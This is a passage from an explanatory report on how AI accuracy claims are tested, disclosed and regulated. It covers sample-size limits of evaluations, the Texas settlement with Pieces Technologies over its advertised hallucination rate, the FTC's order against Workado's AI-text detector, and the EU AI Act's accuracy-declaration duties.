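A small test will miss many changes that matter. If an update doubled the error rate from 3% to 6%, two separate samples of 400 questions each would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Using the same questions before and after the update should improve those odds, since differences between the questions cancel out. The hospital could also roll the update out to one ward first and have pharmacists check every dose there.

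### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Authorities have begun to hold companies accountable for the figures they publish. On September 18, 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024), the office's investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

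Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Healthcare Dive reports that the company called the agreement an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces also said that the attorney general's press release "misrepresents" the agreement. The case therefore didn't establish the true error rate.

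A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. Even if checkers found none, they would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The slogan also leaves unclear what "severe" means and whether the 100,000 are summaries, claims or words.

Under its settlement with the Texas Attorney General, the AI company Pieces must, for five years, disclose what any metric it advertises for its AI's output means and how it calculated the figure (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses, including the risk of injury from inaccurate output. These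 duties bind only Pieces, but any buyer would need the definition and method to interpret a hallucination rate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took a similar approach with Workado, a company that sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing. If so, a high score on academic papers was poor evidence of accuracy on the blog posts and web pages that customers wanted to check. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any effectiveness claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

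### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and some AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A trivia assistant would not normally be high-risk, but an assistant that advises on drug doses could well count as a medical device.

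An amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the sensitive purposes from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the duties for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Article 15 doesn't specify which accuracy metric to use, although it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The maker of model B could declare 97.8% accuracy, counting only the questions the model attempted, or 45%, counting all of them. Li and colleagues object more fundamentally that EU law encourages developers to optimize surface correctness and fails to address subtler harms. The answer about the cold remedy would count as fully accurate under either metric.
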